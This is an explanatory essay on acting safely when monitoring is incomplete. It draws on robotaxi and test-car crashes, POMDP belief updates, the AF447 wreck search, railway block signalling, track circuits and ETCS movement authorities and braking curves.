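# Acting safely when monitoring and sensing are incomplete

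## What is missing when monitoring is incomplete?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions by itself, such as a driverless car or an AI program with access to tools. Most such agents work under some monitoring. Their own sensors check for obstacles. A monitor, meaning a device or program that watches for hazards or forbidden actions, can raise an alarm or intervene. An overseer, the person or system entitled to permit, refuse or stop the agent's actions, may also be watching. Even together, these miss things, and the agent still has to act. Railways, shipping and aviation developed rules for that situation long before driverless cars existed, and robotics and AI researchers have since added mathematical methods for planning when part of the world is out of view.

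A car passing a line of stopped vehicles is about the simplest example. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one such case. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi, empty after dropping off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, was passing five vehicles queued in the oncoming lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle, walked to the front of it and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi was doing 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, though a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet back. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

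Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimates, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Even if that figure is right, it covers only what happened after she came into view, not how fast a car should pass a row of stopped vehicles near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, raises that question in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened its investigation into whether the car “exercised appropriate caution” given where it was and when.

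### Three different gaps

A tall SUV blocked the robotaxi's line of sight, and nobody has reported a faulty sensor. This is a gap in sensing. Monitoring can also be incomplete because the overseer cannot see what the agent is doing, or because nobody listed the hazard, so nothing is set up to detect it. An earlier crash involved these last two problems.

In March 2018 a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with a human operator inside, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with a bicycle. According to the NTSB's report, when the software calculated that only very hard braking (above 7 metres per second squared, or with a very abrupt onset) would prevent a collision, it held off braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. At 44 mph, the speed the car had reached shortly before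 the crash, it would travel about 20 metres in that second. The software did not alert the operator that the delay had begun, even though Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies.

People who oversee software agents mostly see records, and a genuine record can still omit the fact that mattered. *Reconstructive Authority Model* (Fernandez, 2026) separates the integrity of a reading from its coverage. A cryptographic proof can establish that a reading is authentic, but not that it was enough to justify the action. This distinction is worth keeping, even though the theorem behind it nearly restates its assumption (that the provable facts are always fewer than the relevant ones) and the experiments are synthetic. Coverage is most useful as a number, the share of a stated class of hazards that a sensor or monitor would detect in time.

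The Tempe car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". That is slightly overstated. The software predicted an object's path partly from a goal it assigned to objects of that type, and it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still predict a midblock crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, because it ignored the tracking history after every change of classification. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and a better radar probably would not have helped.

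Any monitor can miss a hazard that nobody thought of. *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Torfah, 2025) defines runtime monitoring as extracting information from a running system and evaluating whether the execution satisfies or violates a given property. Someone has to supply that property, and no one has written one for an unforeseen hazard. A coverage figure measured on the listed hazards does not apply to it.

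### State, observation and belief

The usual way to formalize incomplete monitoring comes from operations research, where Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is a standard source for its use in AI.

The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next, including whether a child is standing behind the Suburban. The observation is what the sensors return. Many states can produce the same observation. For example, the side of a Suburban looks the same with or without a child behind it. When an agent's observations do not determine which state the world is in, the agent is under partial observation. The agent can still keep a belief, which is the set of states that fit its observations so far, or the probabilities over those states.

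A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) combines these with actions and rewards. “Markov” means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and not on the earlier history. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, write a POMDP as a tuple $(S, I, Act, O, Z, P, R)$. Here $S$ is the set of states, $I(s)$ is the probability that the world starts in state $s$, and $Act$ is the set of actions. After action $a$ in state $s$ the agent collects a reward $R(s,a)$ and the world moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The agent does not see $s'$. It receives an observation $z$ from the set $Z$, with probability $O(z \mid s')$, and turns its old belief $b$ into a new one $b'$ by Bayes' rule:

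$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s')\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(z \mid s'')\sum_{s} P(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

The sum in the numerator gives the predicted probability of each next state. The factor $O(z \mid s')$ weights each state by how likely it makes the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The *POMDP Tutorial* uses a standard example in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors and the agent may listen before opening one. Listening indicates the correct door 85% of the time. If the agent starts at even odds, one growl on the left raises its belief in “tiger left” to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97.

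*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) models the pedestrian behind an obstacle in the same form. The first variable in the hidden part of the state is 1 if a pedestrian is there and 0 if not. The other variables are the pedestrian's position, velocity and acceleration, and some parameters of behaviour, such as how near the car is when the pedestrian starts to move. The planner has to account for a possible pedestrian until an observation shows whether one is there. Without the first variable, it would have no belief about the pedestrian's existence to update. In these terms, an unlisted hazard is a state missing from $S$, and Bayes' rule cannot add it, whatever the planner observes.

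Designers often don't know the probabilities, so Carr and colleagues use the belief support, the set of states that still have a probability above zero. The support is enough to determine whether an agent can avoid every bad state with certainty, because that depends only on which states are possible. A shield, a component that blocks every action not shown to be safe under a model of the world, can therefore run on the support alone. But when an imperfect monitor raises no alarm, the hazard stays in the support, though it may become less probable.

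### What silence proves

How much less probable depends on three numbers. Let $p$ be the probability of the hazard before the reading, $c$ the probability of an alarm if the hazard is present, and $f$ the probability of an alarm if it is absent. Silence can mean a hazard that the monitor missed, with probability $p(1-c)$, or no hazard and no false alarm, with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. So

$$P(\text{hazard given silence}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

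If $p = 0.001$ and $f = 0$, then with $c = 0.9$ the result is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.999), or about 0.0001, so the risk after silence is roughly a tenth of what it was before. With $c = 0$ the result is 0.001, so the risk is unchanged.

Put another way, each quiet reading multiplies the odds of the hazard by $(1-c)/(1-f)$. A hazard outside coverage has no influence on the alarm, so an alarm is as likely with the hazard as without it. That makes $c$ equal to $f$ and the multiplier equal to 1, and a thousand quiet readings multiply the odds by 1 a thousand times. A monitor's long quiet record is therefore no evidence about hazards outside its coverage. (An accident-free record is different evidence, because a crash is itself a detector with nearly full coverage. It just comes too late.)

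Repetition can mislead even where coverage is high. A coverage of 0.9 might mean that every look has an independent 0.9 chance of catching the hazard. It might also mean that the monitor always catches nine hazards in ten and never catches the tenth, however often it looks. With $p = 0.001$ and $f = 0$, the remaining risk comes out very differently:

| Quiet readings in a row | Independent 0.9 chance at each look | Always catches 90% of hazards, never the rest | Hazard outside coverage |
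|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The search for Air France Flight 447 ran into this problem. The airliner crashed in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders and detected nothing, and later sonar searches also failed. French investigators then asked Stone, Keller and colleagues for a probability map of the wreck's location, which the team describes in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). The team represented the possible crash sites by 75,000 points. After each failed search, they multiplied each point's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights. This applies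 the formula above to many locations, with no false alarms.

For the beacons, the team capped the listening sensors' detection probability at 0.9 because, in their experience, figures from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. They judged that a single beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. Since they didn't know whether the two beacons would survive or fail together, they averaged the cases and got a 0.77 chance of hearing at least one. No beacon was heard, so the team cut the weight of every point near a ship's track to 23% of what it had been, before rescaling.

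The wreck lay in the area that the ships had covered. Investigators recovered one beacon, connected it to a fully charged battery and got no signal. Very probably both beacons had died in the crash, in which case the detection probability was zero and the month of silence carried no information about the location. The team could have recognized this possibility from its own figures. If the wreck was within range, the chance of silence was 0.23, and two dead beacons accounted for about 0.16 of that. So if the wreck was within range, the silence should have raised the estimated chance that both beacons were dead from 16% to around 70%.

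The team did have doubts about the beacons, and drew a second map that assumed they had failed. The wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map, and the 2011 search found it within a week. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, accepts that a single calculation of beacon failure and wreck location together would have been better than two maps. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area as already searched. The 2026 derailment at Adamuz, in Spain, raised a similar doubt about a railway detector.

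The same team interpreted another lack of detections more cautiously. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days before they found any. The analysts assigned a 0.7 probability to that search having been ineffective for unknown reasons, so no location could lose more than 30% of its weight, however thoroughly it appeared to have been searched. They had more confidence in the sonar, partly because it had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the sea floor, which was direct evidence that it worked.

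### What an agent can do about it

An agent that cannot close a gap can still slow down, work under a narrower permission, look again, ask, or stop.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulates a car approaching the crest of a hill, in one version with a stationary vehicle out of view beyond it. The planner's fallback is to brake as hard as possible after one planning cycle of 0.2 seconds. It limits the car's speed so that this fallback would still work if a stationary vehicle appeared just beyond the visible road. A variant of the planner without this precaution could not stop in time. The precaution lengthens the trip at every such crest, even when the road beyond is empty, because the car has to slow down before its sensors can detect whether the road is blocked.

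A permission is a stated limit on what an agent may do, to what, for how long and under which conditions. In Fernandez's scheme, an agent whose coverage is adequate for only part of an action gets permission for that part, and must halt or defer if coverage is adequate for none of it. This leaves some work undone, and someone has to spend time setting the limits, which guard only against the problems that person foresees. Uber's test car in Tempe had a permission of this kind. It could drive itself only on an 11.2-mile loop, at no more than 45 mph and not in heavy rain or snow, but Uber did not restrict driving in the dark.

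Looking again also takes time, and it doesn't help if the new look has the same blind spot as the old one. In the tiger problem, the second growl is informative because listening errors are independent by assumption. Another month of listening for dead beacons would have added nothing, but sonar, which did not need the beacons, found the wreck.

Asking a person takes up their attention and causes delay, and it helps only if they know something the agent doesn't. After the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. But no one could have answered a question in the instant between the girl's appearance and the impact. The company could have decided months earlier how fast its cars should drive past a school at drop-off time.

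Stopping interrupts or ends the task, and a stopped vehicle can itself be a hazard. Unnecessary stops also cause problems, and concern about them can distort a design. Uber delayed emergency braking for that one second because it worried that false alarms would trigger unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. If the car then calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact. Uber changed that after the crash.

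Some of these responses are much weaker against a hazard that nobody listed. A second look helps only if something in the system would recognise the hazard, and asking someone helps only if that person happens to notice it. Slowing down doesn't depend on recognition in the same way, because a slower car has more time to react to whatever comes out from behind the SUV, including things the car's designers never considered.

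## How does a train run safely beyond its driver's view?

A fast train can't stop for anything that appears ahead, as a slow car near a school can, because steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. A passenger train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop from 160 km/h, and on a curve or in fog its driver may see only a small part of that. From 40 km/h the same brakes need about 90 metres. That is short enough for running on sight (in Spanish, *marcha a la vista*), which means driving slowly enough to stop within the track seen to be clear. The EU railway agency (ERA)'s *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) for the European Train Control System (ETCS) defines “driving on sight” similarly. The method works for stationary obstacles, but if another train is approaching on the same track, the two trains' combined stopping distances must fit within the distance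 between them.

Trains would be very slow if drivers relied only on what they could see. To go faster, a driver needs someone or something else to confirm that the line ahead is clear, and needs to receive that information before braking has to begin.

### From time to distance

Early railways kept trains apart by time. After a train passed, a man beside the track held the next one for a fixed number of minutes. This assumed that the train in front had kept moving. He could not tell from a clock whether that train had reached the next station or stopped around the bend, so he could not be sure it was safe to send the next one.

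On 12 June 1889 an excursion train carrying Sunday-school children and their families stalled on a steep climb outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew divided it, meaning to take the front part over the summit first, and left ten vehicles on the slope. The train's vacuum brake worked only on vehicles connected to the engine, so a hand brake and some stones under the wheels had to hold the rest. These failed, and the vehicles ran back down the hill. Another passenger train had left Armagh about 20 minutes after the excursion, as the time-interval rules allowed. Its driver braked when he saw the carriages coming towards him, but they hit his train and about 80 people died.

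Under distance-based working, the second train would have stayed at Armagh, because the excursion had not yet left the section. A brake that applied itself when the train separated would have held the ten vehicles. Within three months Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act 1889. It empowered the Board of Trade to order railways to adopt block working on passenger lines, to interlock points and signals, and to fit passenger trains with continuous brakes that apply themselves if the connection fails. The University of Warwick's *Back to the Future*, a set of lecture notes comparing railways with computing, calls the three changes "lock", "block" and "brake".

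None of these ideas was new in 1889, and some railwaymen had argued against them. The Warwick notes quote John Chester Craven of the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway, who wrote in 1861 that working trains by telegraph would take responsibility away from drivers and might increase the risk of accidents. He was responding to the official report on a collision in Clayton Tunnel, on his company's line, where the signalmen at each end already had a telegraph.

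A signal there had failed to return to danger behind a train, and a second train followed the first into the tunnel. The second driver glimpsed a red flag, stopped inside the tunnel and began to back out. The signalman at the entrance telegraphed to ask whether the tunnel was clear. His colleague at the other end had just seen the first train leave and answered that it was, so the signalman sent in a third train, which hit the second and killed twenty-three people. Craven had a point, because a telegraph can carry a wrong answer as quickly as a right one. But the remedy was a stricter procedure that left no doubt about which train a message concerned.

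### Block, interlocking and track circuit

Block working divides a line into sections and normally allows only one train into each. With a signalman at each end of a section, A where trains enter and B where they leave, it goes like this:

1. A asks B to accept a train.
2. B accepts it only if the previous train has left the section and the line is clear for the new one.
3. A clears the signal, the train enters, and A puts the signal back to danger.
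4. B watches the train leave and looks for the lamp on its last vehicle.
5. B tells A that the section is clear.

The tail lamp matters because a train can leave carriages behind. At Armagh, the front portion would have reached the next signal box without a tail lamp, so the signalman there would have known that carriages were still in the section. Modern systems have the same problem, now discussed as train integrity, which ERA defines as the “level of belief” that the train is complete and has left no coaches or wagons behind.

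A block section separates trains following one another on the same track. Where tracks join or cross, railways also need interlocking, which prevents signallers from clearing conflicting routes at the same time. Suppose two lines merge at a junction. Before the signal on the left-hand line can clear, the points must be set for that line and the signal on the right-hand line must be red. Once the left-hand signal has cleared, the interlocking holds the points in place and keeps the right-hand signal red. Early interlockings did this with metal bars that stopped a signalman from pulling the wrong lever. Later ones use relays or computers.

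Network Rail's *Signalling Principles Handbook* (2023), from the company that runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, lists the risks that this logic has to control: movable track failing to form a continuous path for the wheels, a collision with another train “legitimately present”, and errors in issuing or withdrawing a movement authority. Interlocking guarantees that the railway's own permissions don't conflict, but it doesn't guarantee that the line is clear of obstructions such as a fallen tree, which isn't on the handbook's list. It also leaves signalmen less freedom to improvise, and the Warwick notes record an early complaint that they would lose their discretion in an emergency.

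A signalman can see only the track near his box, so track circuits detect trains on the rest. A track circuit is an electrical circuit through the rails that shows whether a train occupies a section. Insulated joints separate the section from its neighbours. A low-voltage supply at one end sends current along one rail, through the coil of a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the other end, and back along the other rail. While current flows through the coil, it holds a set of contacts closed, and the section reads "clear". When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and the current flows through them instead of the coil. The coil releases the contacts, which drop open, and the section reads "occupied". In a relay interlocking, the contacts for the track, the points and the conflicting signals are wired in series in the circuit that clears a signal, so the signal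 stays red if any of them is open.

### Why a fault reads as a train

If someone cuts a wire to the relay, or the power fails, the contacts drop just as they would for a train. The American inventor William Robinson patented this arrangement in 1872. In his earlier system, a train completed the circuit, which set the signal to danger. If the battery died, the signal stayed at clear even with a train in the section.

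The probabilities used earlier for silent monitors also apply here, with “occupied” as the alarm. Whether or not a train is there, a dead battery makes the probability of an alarm zero in Robinson's earlier version and one in the later version. A dead circuit therefore gives no information about the section in either version, but trains keep running in the earlier one and stop in the later one. ERA's *ERTMS/ETCS Functional Requirements Specification* (2007) accordingly notes that “track occupied could mean: track not determined free”.

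A design is fail-safe if it makes foreseeable faults produce the restrictive outcome in this way. The drawback is false alarms, since every cut cable stops trains on a line that may well be empty.

Track circuits also detect some broken rails, because a rail that snaps and pulls apart interrupts the current. They miss the damage if the broken ends touch, the crack goes only partway through, or another conductor bridges the gap, because current still flows. This limit is relevant to the 2026 derailment at Adamuz. Many lines instead use axle counters, which compare the number of axles entering a section with the number leaving. Axle counters cannot detect a broken rail because they don't send current along the whole rail.

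In a wrong-side failure, a fault produces the permissive outcome, such as a "clear" reading for an occupied section. Rust or crushed leaves can insulate a train's wheels from the rails, so the relay never drops. In 2009, near Fort Totten station in Washington, a faulty track circuit failed to detect a stopped train, and another train ran into it. ERA calls a wrong-side failure "protected" if some other part of the signalling still gives acceptable protection, and "unprotected" otherwise.

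The Office of Rail and Road's *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a risk review by Britain's rail regulator, gives the crash at Clapham Junction in London in December 1988 as its example. During rewiring work, a technician had left an old wire loose at one end and still connected at the other. The loose end touched its former terminal and fed current to a relay that should have lost its supply when a train occupied the track. The signal behind a stationary train showed proceed as a result, and the collision that followed killed 35 people. ERA's definition of fail-safe covers “any expected failure”, and the Clapham circuit was designed to be safe if a wire was missing, but not if there was an extra one. Like a monitor with an incomplete list of hazards, a fail-safe design may not protect against a failure that nobody expected.

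Wrong-side failures can also go unnoticed. A right-side failure stops traffic, so somebody complains, but a section that wrongly reads "clear" may cause no trouble until a second train arrives. The regulator says that at many signal boxes, signallers may notice that a track circuit has missed a train only if they are looking at the right part of a panel at the right time, so the reported number may be too low. Newer systems can raise an alert when track circuits operate in an unexpected order. For example, if a train disappears from one section without appearing in the next, something is wrong with a detector.

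### Movement authority

At high speed a driver has little time to read a signal beside the track, so the European Train Control System (ETCS) displays the train's movement authority in the cab. A movement authority is permission to run to a stated point and no further. Under the operating rules of the European Union (2025), equipment supervises the train's speed on the way.

The authority covers one or more sections of line and ends at a point where the target speed is zero. It comes with a description of the track that includes at least the speed limits and gradients. The on-board computer combines these with data about the train to calculate braking curves, and it applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast to stop in time. ERA's 2007 specification requires the equipment to reject an authority if the track data do not cover its full length, so a train cannot use one to enter track for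 which its computer has no speed limits or gradients.

In Level 1 of ETCS, the train receives its authority mainly from balises, which are transponders mounted on the track. In Level 2, the authority comes by radio from a radio block centre, which collects position reports from trains. As the line ahead clears, the centre sends a new authority with a more distant end, and the train can carry on without braking. If a signal clears after a Level 1 train has passed one balise, the on-board computer may not receive the new authority until the next, so the train approaches that balise at a limited "release speed" to pick it up.

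Taking permission back is harder, because a moving train needs distance to stop. ERA's specification calls for a co-operative procedure:

- The radio block centre proposes a nearer end point.
- The on-board computer checks whether the train can still stop there.
- If it can't, the computer rejects the request and keeps the old end point.

Until the computer accepts, the centre has to treat the old authority as still in use and can't safely give that track to another train. In an emergency, the centre can order one train, or every train in an area, to brake at once. It can also send a conditional stop for a location, which a train ignores if it has already passed it.

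Permission can also expire. A section of the authority may have a timer, and when it runs out, the on-board equipment shortens the authority to exclude that section. This needs no message from the centre, so it works even if the radio has failed.

ERA's specification lets each country choose among three ways for a train to react when it loses radio contact. The train can apply its emergency brake immediately, apply its full service brake immediately, or continue to the end of its existing authority while the display shows the driver that contact is lost.

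Continuing can be consistent with the fail-safe principle, because the centre issued that authority on evidence about a particular stretch of track, and losing the radio doesn't by itself cancel that evidence. But the train can no longer receive new information, including an order to stop. Letting it continue is therefore reasonable for conflicts that the interlocking already prevents, but harder to justify for hazards that appear after the centre issued the authority. If a fault in the on-board equipment compromises supervision, however, the specification requires the equipment to stop the train.

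### Driving with less protection

In Full Supervision, the normal ETCS mode, the equipment protects against excessive speed and running past the end of the authority. This requires complete information. ETCS has other modes for when some of it is missing, in which the driver does part of the work.

| Mode | What is known about the track ahead | What the equipment enforces | What the driver must do |
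|---|---|---|---|
| Full Supervision | The train has an authority and full track data | Speed limits and the end of the authority | Drive within the displayed limits |
| On Sight | The train has an authority, but another train may be on the track | At least a maximum speed, with the end of the authority | Stop short of anything in the way |
| Staff Responsible | The train has no ordinary movement authority | A maximum speed | Take full responsibility for the movement |

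On Sight suits a section that is detected as occupied, whether because of another train or a failed track circuit. The braking curves don't account for vehicles standing on the track, so only the driver can prevent the train from hitting them. The driver must acknowledge this before entering the section. At the radio block centre's request, the driver can also confirm by sight that the track is clear to the end of the On Sight section, and the centre can use that confirmation in deciding whether to give Full Supervision again.

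Staff Responsible relies more on people. On lines without trackside signals, the driver first informs the signaller. Under European Union rules, the signaller then checks that the conditions for the route are met and issues a formal instruction that authorises the start and lists any restrictions on the line. The train may run to the next ETCS stop marker, a board at a potential stopping point, and may pass it only if the signaller specifically authorises that. The driver must also keep to the lowest applicable speed limit. A computer does not enforce the end of this authorisation the way it does under Full Supervision.

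If an automatic change of mode gives the driver more responsibility, ERA's specification requires the equipment to request an acknowledgement and to brake if the driver doesn't give one. National signalling systems have a separate procedure, which also requires an acknowledgement. Uber's test car in Tempe gave its operator no such prompt when it delayed braking.

### What train protection leaves uncovered

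Automatic train protection, which is part of ETCS, applies the brakes when a driver doesn't obey a signal or speed limit. Britain decided against installing full protection across its network because of the cost, and instead fitted the simpler Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) at higher-risk signals, junctions and speed restrictions. TPWS was meant to last until 2009 at the latest, but most of the network still uses it.

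The Office of Rail and Road estimates that TPWS removed about 85% of the risk from trains passing red signals on the main line. It also says that no such event has caused a main-line death since the 1999 regulations took effect. The regulator presumably doesn't count the collision near Talerddig, in Wales, in October 2024. A train failed to stop in a passing loop because its wheels slid on the rails, and it hit an oncoming train on the single line beyond, killing a passenger. That line uses ETCS, which can apply the brakes but can't make a train stop in time if its wheels don't have enough grip. The regulator says that every train protection system depends on brakes that stop trains consistently.

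Wrong data can also undermine the system. If someone enters a braking capability higher than the train's real one, ETCS will calculate stopping distances that are too short. If the entry is too low, the train merely brakes early and loses time. Freight trains are a particular concern because their make-up changes.

Some older TPWS equipment doesn't monitor itself in service. If an antenna on the train breaks, the train loses its protection and the driver gets no warning, whereas a track circuit is designed to show the track as occupied when it fails. No form of train protection would have prevented the Clapham collision, because the signal wrongly showed proceed and the driver obeyed it.

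A driver can also undo the protection after it has worked. In what the regulator calls "reset and go", TPWS stops a train, but the driver wrongly resets the equipment and continues without the signaller's authority towards the hazard the signal was guarding against. The regulator says the latest TPWS equipment reduces this risk, but doesn't say by how much.

ETCS has a stricter rule for the same situation. If a train passes the end of its authority, the equipment triggers a “trip”, an emergency brake application that the driver cannot cancel until the train is stationary. Under European Union rules, the driver may then restart only after the signaller has issued a specific instruction. Under ERA's 2007 specification, however, the driver “shall be able to continue the movement” after acknowledging the trip. The specification also requires a radio block centre to be able to prevent unauthorised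 movements in its area. Where no such centre is supervising the train, preventing an unauthorised restart depends largely on the driver waiting for the signaller's instruction.

The underlying principle is that a train may proceed only with positive evidence that the way is clear, and must otherwise stop. This principle is older than the track circuit. In March 1840 Daniel Gooch, the Great Western Railway's locomotive superintendent, issued a regulation for trains entering Reading station, which the University of Warwick notes reproduce. A ball hoisted on a mast meant that the train could enter, and “if the ball is not visible the Train must not pass it.” The rule would stop a train in fog, or if the rope broke or the signalman was absent, without Gooch having to list those cases.

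## How much room must be kept for stopping?

A movement authority sets the point a train may not pass, but the train will stop there only if it starts braking early enough. An agent's stopping margin is the distance, time or, for software, number of actions it keeps in reserve so it can stop before doing harm. For trains and cars the margin is a distance, and a simple formula gives a first estimate.

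During the reaction time $\tau$, the vehicle carries on at speed $v$ and covers $v\tau$. It then slows at a constant deceleration $a$. This takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/(2a)$. The stopping distance is therefore

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A passenger train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared, after a 2-second delay before the brakes act, would need about 110 metres to stop from 40 km/h. It would cover 22 metres during the delay and 88 metres while braking. From 200 km/h it would need about 2.3 kilometres, with 111 metres covered during the delay and 2,205 metres while braking. The braking distance is 25 times as long at five times the speed.

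A driver running on sight has the opposite problem, because the clear distance is fixed and the driver has to choose a speed. Multiplying the formula by $2a$ and rearranging gives $v^2 + 2a\tau v - 2ad = 0$. The positive solution is the highest speed that the clear distance allows:

$$v = -a\tau + \sqrt{a^2\tau^2 + 2ad}$$

For the same train, this gives:

| Clear distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|
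| 50 m | about 25 km/h |
| 200 m | about 55 km/h |
| 500 m | about 90 km/h |
| 1,000 m | about 130 km/h |
| 2,000 m | about 185 km/h |

The stopping distance has to stay clear until the vehicle has stopped. On a road, that means allowing for people who are still out of sight.

Both formulas assume exact values for speed, reaction time, deceleration and distance, but on a moving train all four are estimates. The braking distance grows by 21% if the true speed is 10% higher than measured, but by only 11% if the brakes are 10% weaker than expected.

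### How ETCS allows for error

ETCS applies the same physics but replaces each uncertain quantity with a pessimistic one. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) sets out the method. (The agency is ERA under its older name.)

The onboard computer starts from the point where the train must stop and works backwards. For each speed, it finds the last place where a train with its emergency brake already fully on could still stop in time. Together these places form the emergency brake deceleration curve. The curve would be a single parabola if deceleration were constant, but braking strength varies with speed and the slope varies along the line. The computer therefore adds a braking term that depends on speed to a slope term that depends on position, which makes the curve a chain of parabolic arcs.

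A train takes time to develop its full braking force, so the computer has to act before the train reaches this curve. Several times a second, the computer calculates how far the train would travel between the brake command and full braking, and uses that distance to set the emergency brake intervention limit. If the train passes that limit, the computer commands the emergency brake whatever the driver is doing.

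Each input to this calculation errs on the side of braking early:

- **Speed.** The computer assumes that the train is going faster than the measured speed, by 2.98% in the agency's example at 160 km/h.
- **Position.** The train measures its position from the last balise it passed, and the error grows as it travels. The European Union Agency for Railways' *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) gives the standard allowance as 5 metres plus 5% of the distance travelled since then. One kilometre after a balise, the front of the train could be 55 metres further along than measured, and the computer moves the intervention limit back accordingly.
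- **Brake build-up.** If the train is accelerating when the computer commands the brake, the calculation assumes that it goes on accelerating while the braking force builds up.
- **Slope.** Spinning wheels and motors make a train respond a little less to a slope. If nobody has entered a figure for this rotating mass, ERA's tool uses the highest standard value uphill and the lowest downhill. It therefore underestimates how much a climb helps and overestimates how much a descent hurts.

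The driver gets several chances to brake before the computer intervenes. The display first signals the driver to brake, usually 9 seconds before the permitted speed starts to fall. If the train then exceeds the permitted speed, the driver gets a warning and has 4 seconds to correct the speed before the train reaches the intervention limit. Some trains apply the ordinary service brake first, because frequent emergency braking can damage the train and the track.

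### How much braking to count on

Deceleration is the hardest quantity to pin down, since it depends on the condition of many parts and on the grip between wheel and rail. Engineers start from the nominal emergency deceleration, which they establish under set reference conditions with every brake working. The European Railway Agency then gives this formula for the deceleration that the computer may rely on:

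$$\text{A\_brake\_safe} = \text{A\_brake\_emergency} \cdot \text{Kdry\_rst}(\text{M\_NVEBCL}) \cdot \{\text{Kwet\_rst} + \text{M\_NVAVADH} \cdot (1 - \text{Kwet\_rst})\}$$

A_brake_emergency is the nominal deceleration. Kdry_rst is the correction factor for dry rails, which allows for weaker braking when pads and cylinders vary or components fail. Engineers can find it by simulating a very large number of emergency stops with randomly chosen faults and variations. M_NVEBCL is the confidence level, which sets how often braking may be weaker than the factor allows for. At 99.999999%, that is one stop in 100 million.

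Kwet_rst is the correction factor for wet rails. It comes from field tests at a standard reduced level of grip, because grip on wet rails is very hard to model. M_NVAVADH is a weight that ranges from 0, where the full wet-rail reduction applies, to 1, where the bracket equals 1 and there is no reduction.

The train's operator supplies the two correction factors, while the infrastructure manager sets the confidence level and the weight. The defaults are strict, with a confidence level of 99.9999999% and a weight of 0.

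One of the agency's examples is a three-coach passenger train travelling at 160 km/h down a slope of 10 metres per kilometre. From the first invitation to brake, the computer allows 2,107 metres, which divide up like this:

| Allowance | Distance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's time after the invitation to brake | 400 m | 9 s |
| Driver's time before intervention | 178 m | 4 s |
| Error in measured speed | 81 m | 2.98% |
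| Brake build-up | 156 m | 3.5 s |
| Downhill slope | 144 m | 10 m per km |
| Variation and faults in the brakes | 310 m | one stop in 100 million |
| Wet rails | 77 m | full reduction |
| Nominal emergency braking | 760 m | about 1.3 m/s² |

Nominal braking accounts for only about a third of the distance. The two correction factors reduce the assumed deceleration from about 1.3 to 0.86 metres per second squared, and the slope reduces it to about 0.77. The computer allows about 1,530 metres for stopping from the intervention limit. With nominal braking on that slope, the train would need about 980 metres and would stop about 550 metres early. Most emergency stops end early because the margin is there for the rare stop when the brakes perform poorly.

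The agency also calculates the distance for the same train using a cruder description of its brakes. In this method, which operators use for trains whose make-up changes, someone enters the braking power as a single percentage and the computer converts it into a deceleration. The distance rises by 357 metres to 2,464 metres, even though the train and its brakes are the same.

### Reliable computers and unreliable grip

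ETCS equipment on a train has a tolerable hazard rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, which means it may fail to command the brakes when needed at most once in a billion hours. The agency warns that people often confuse this figure with the reliability of the train's own brakes.

The confusion is easy to make because the default confidence level also allows one failure in a billion, but per emergency stop rather than per hour. That figure covers only what the brake model includes. The European Committee for Standardization's current method for calculating the dry-rail factor, in *Railway applications* (2025), includes random failures and variations. It leaves out systematic failures, such as a mistake in a design document or in software, and relies on design reviews and quality control to catch them.

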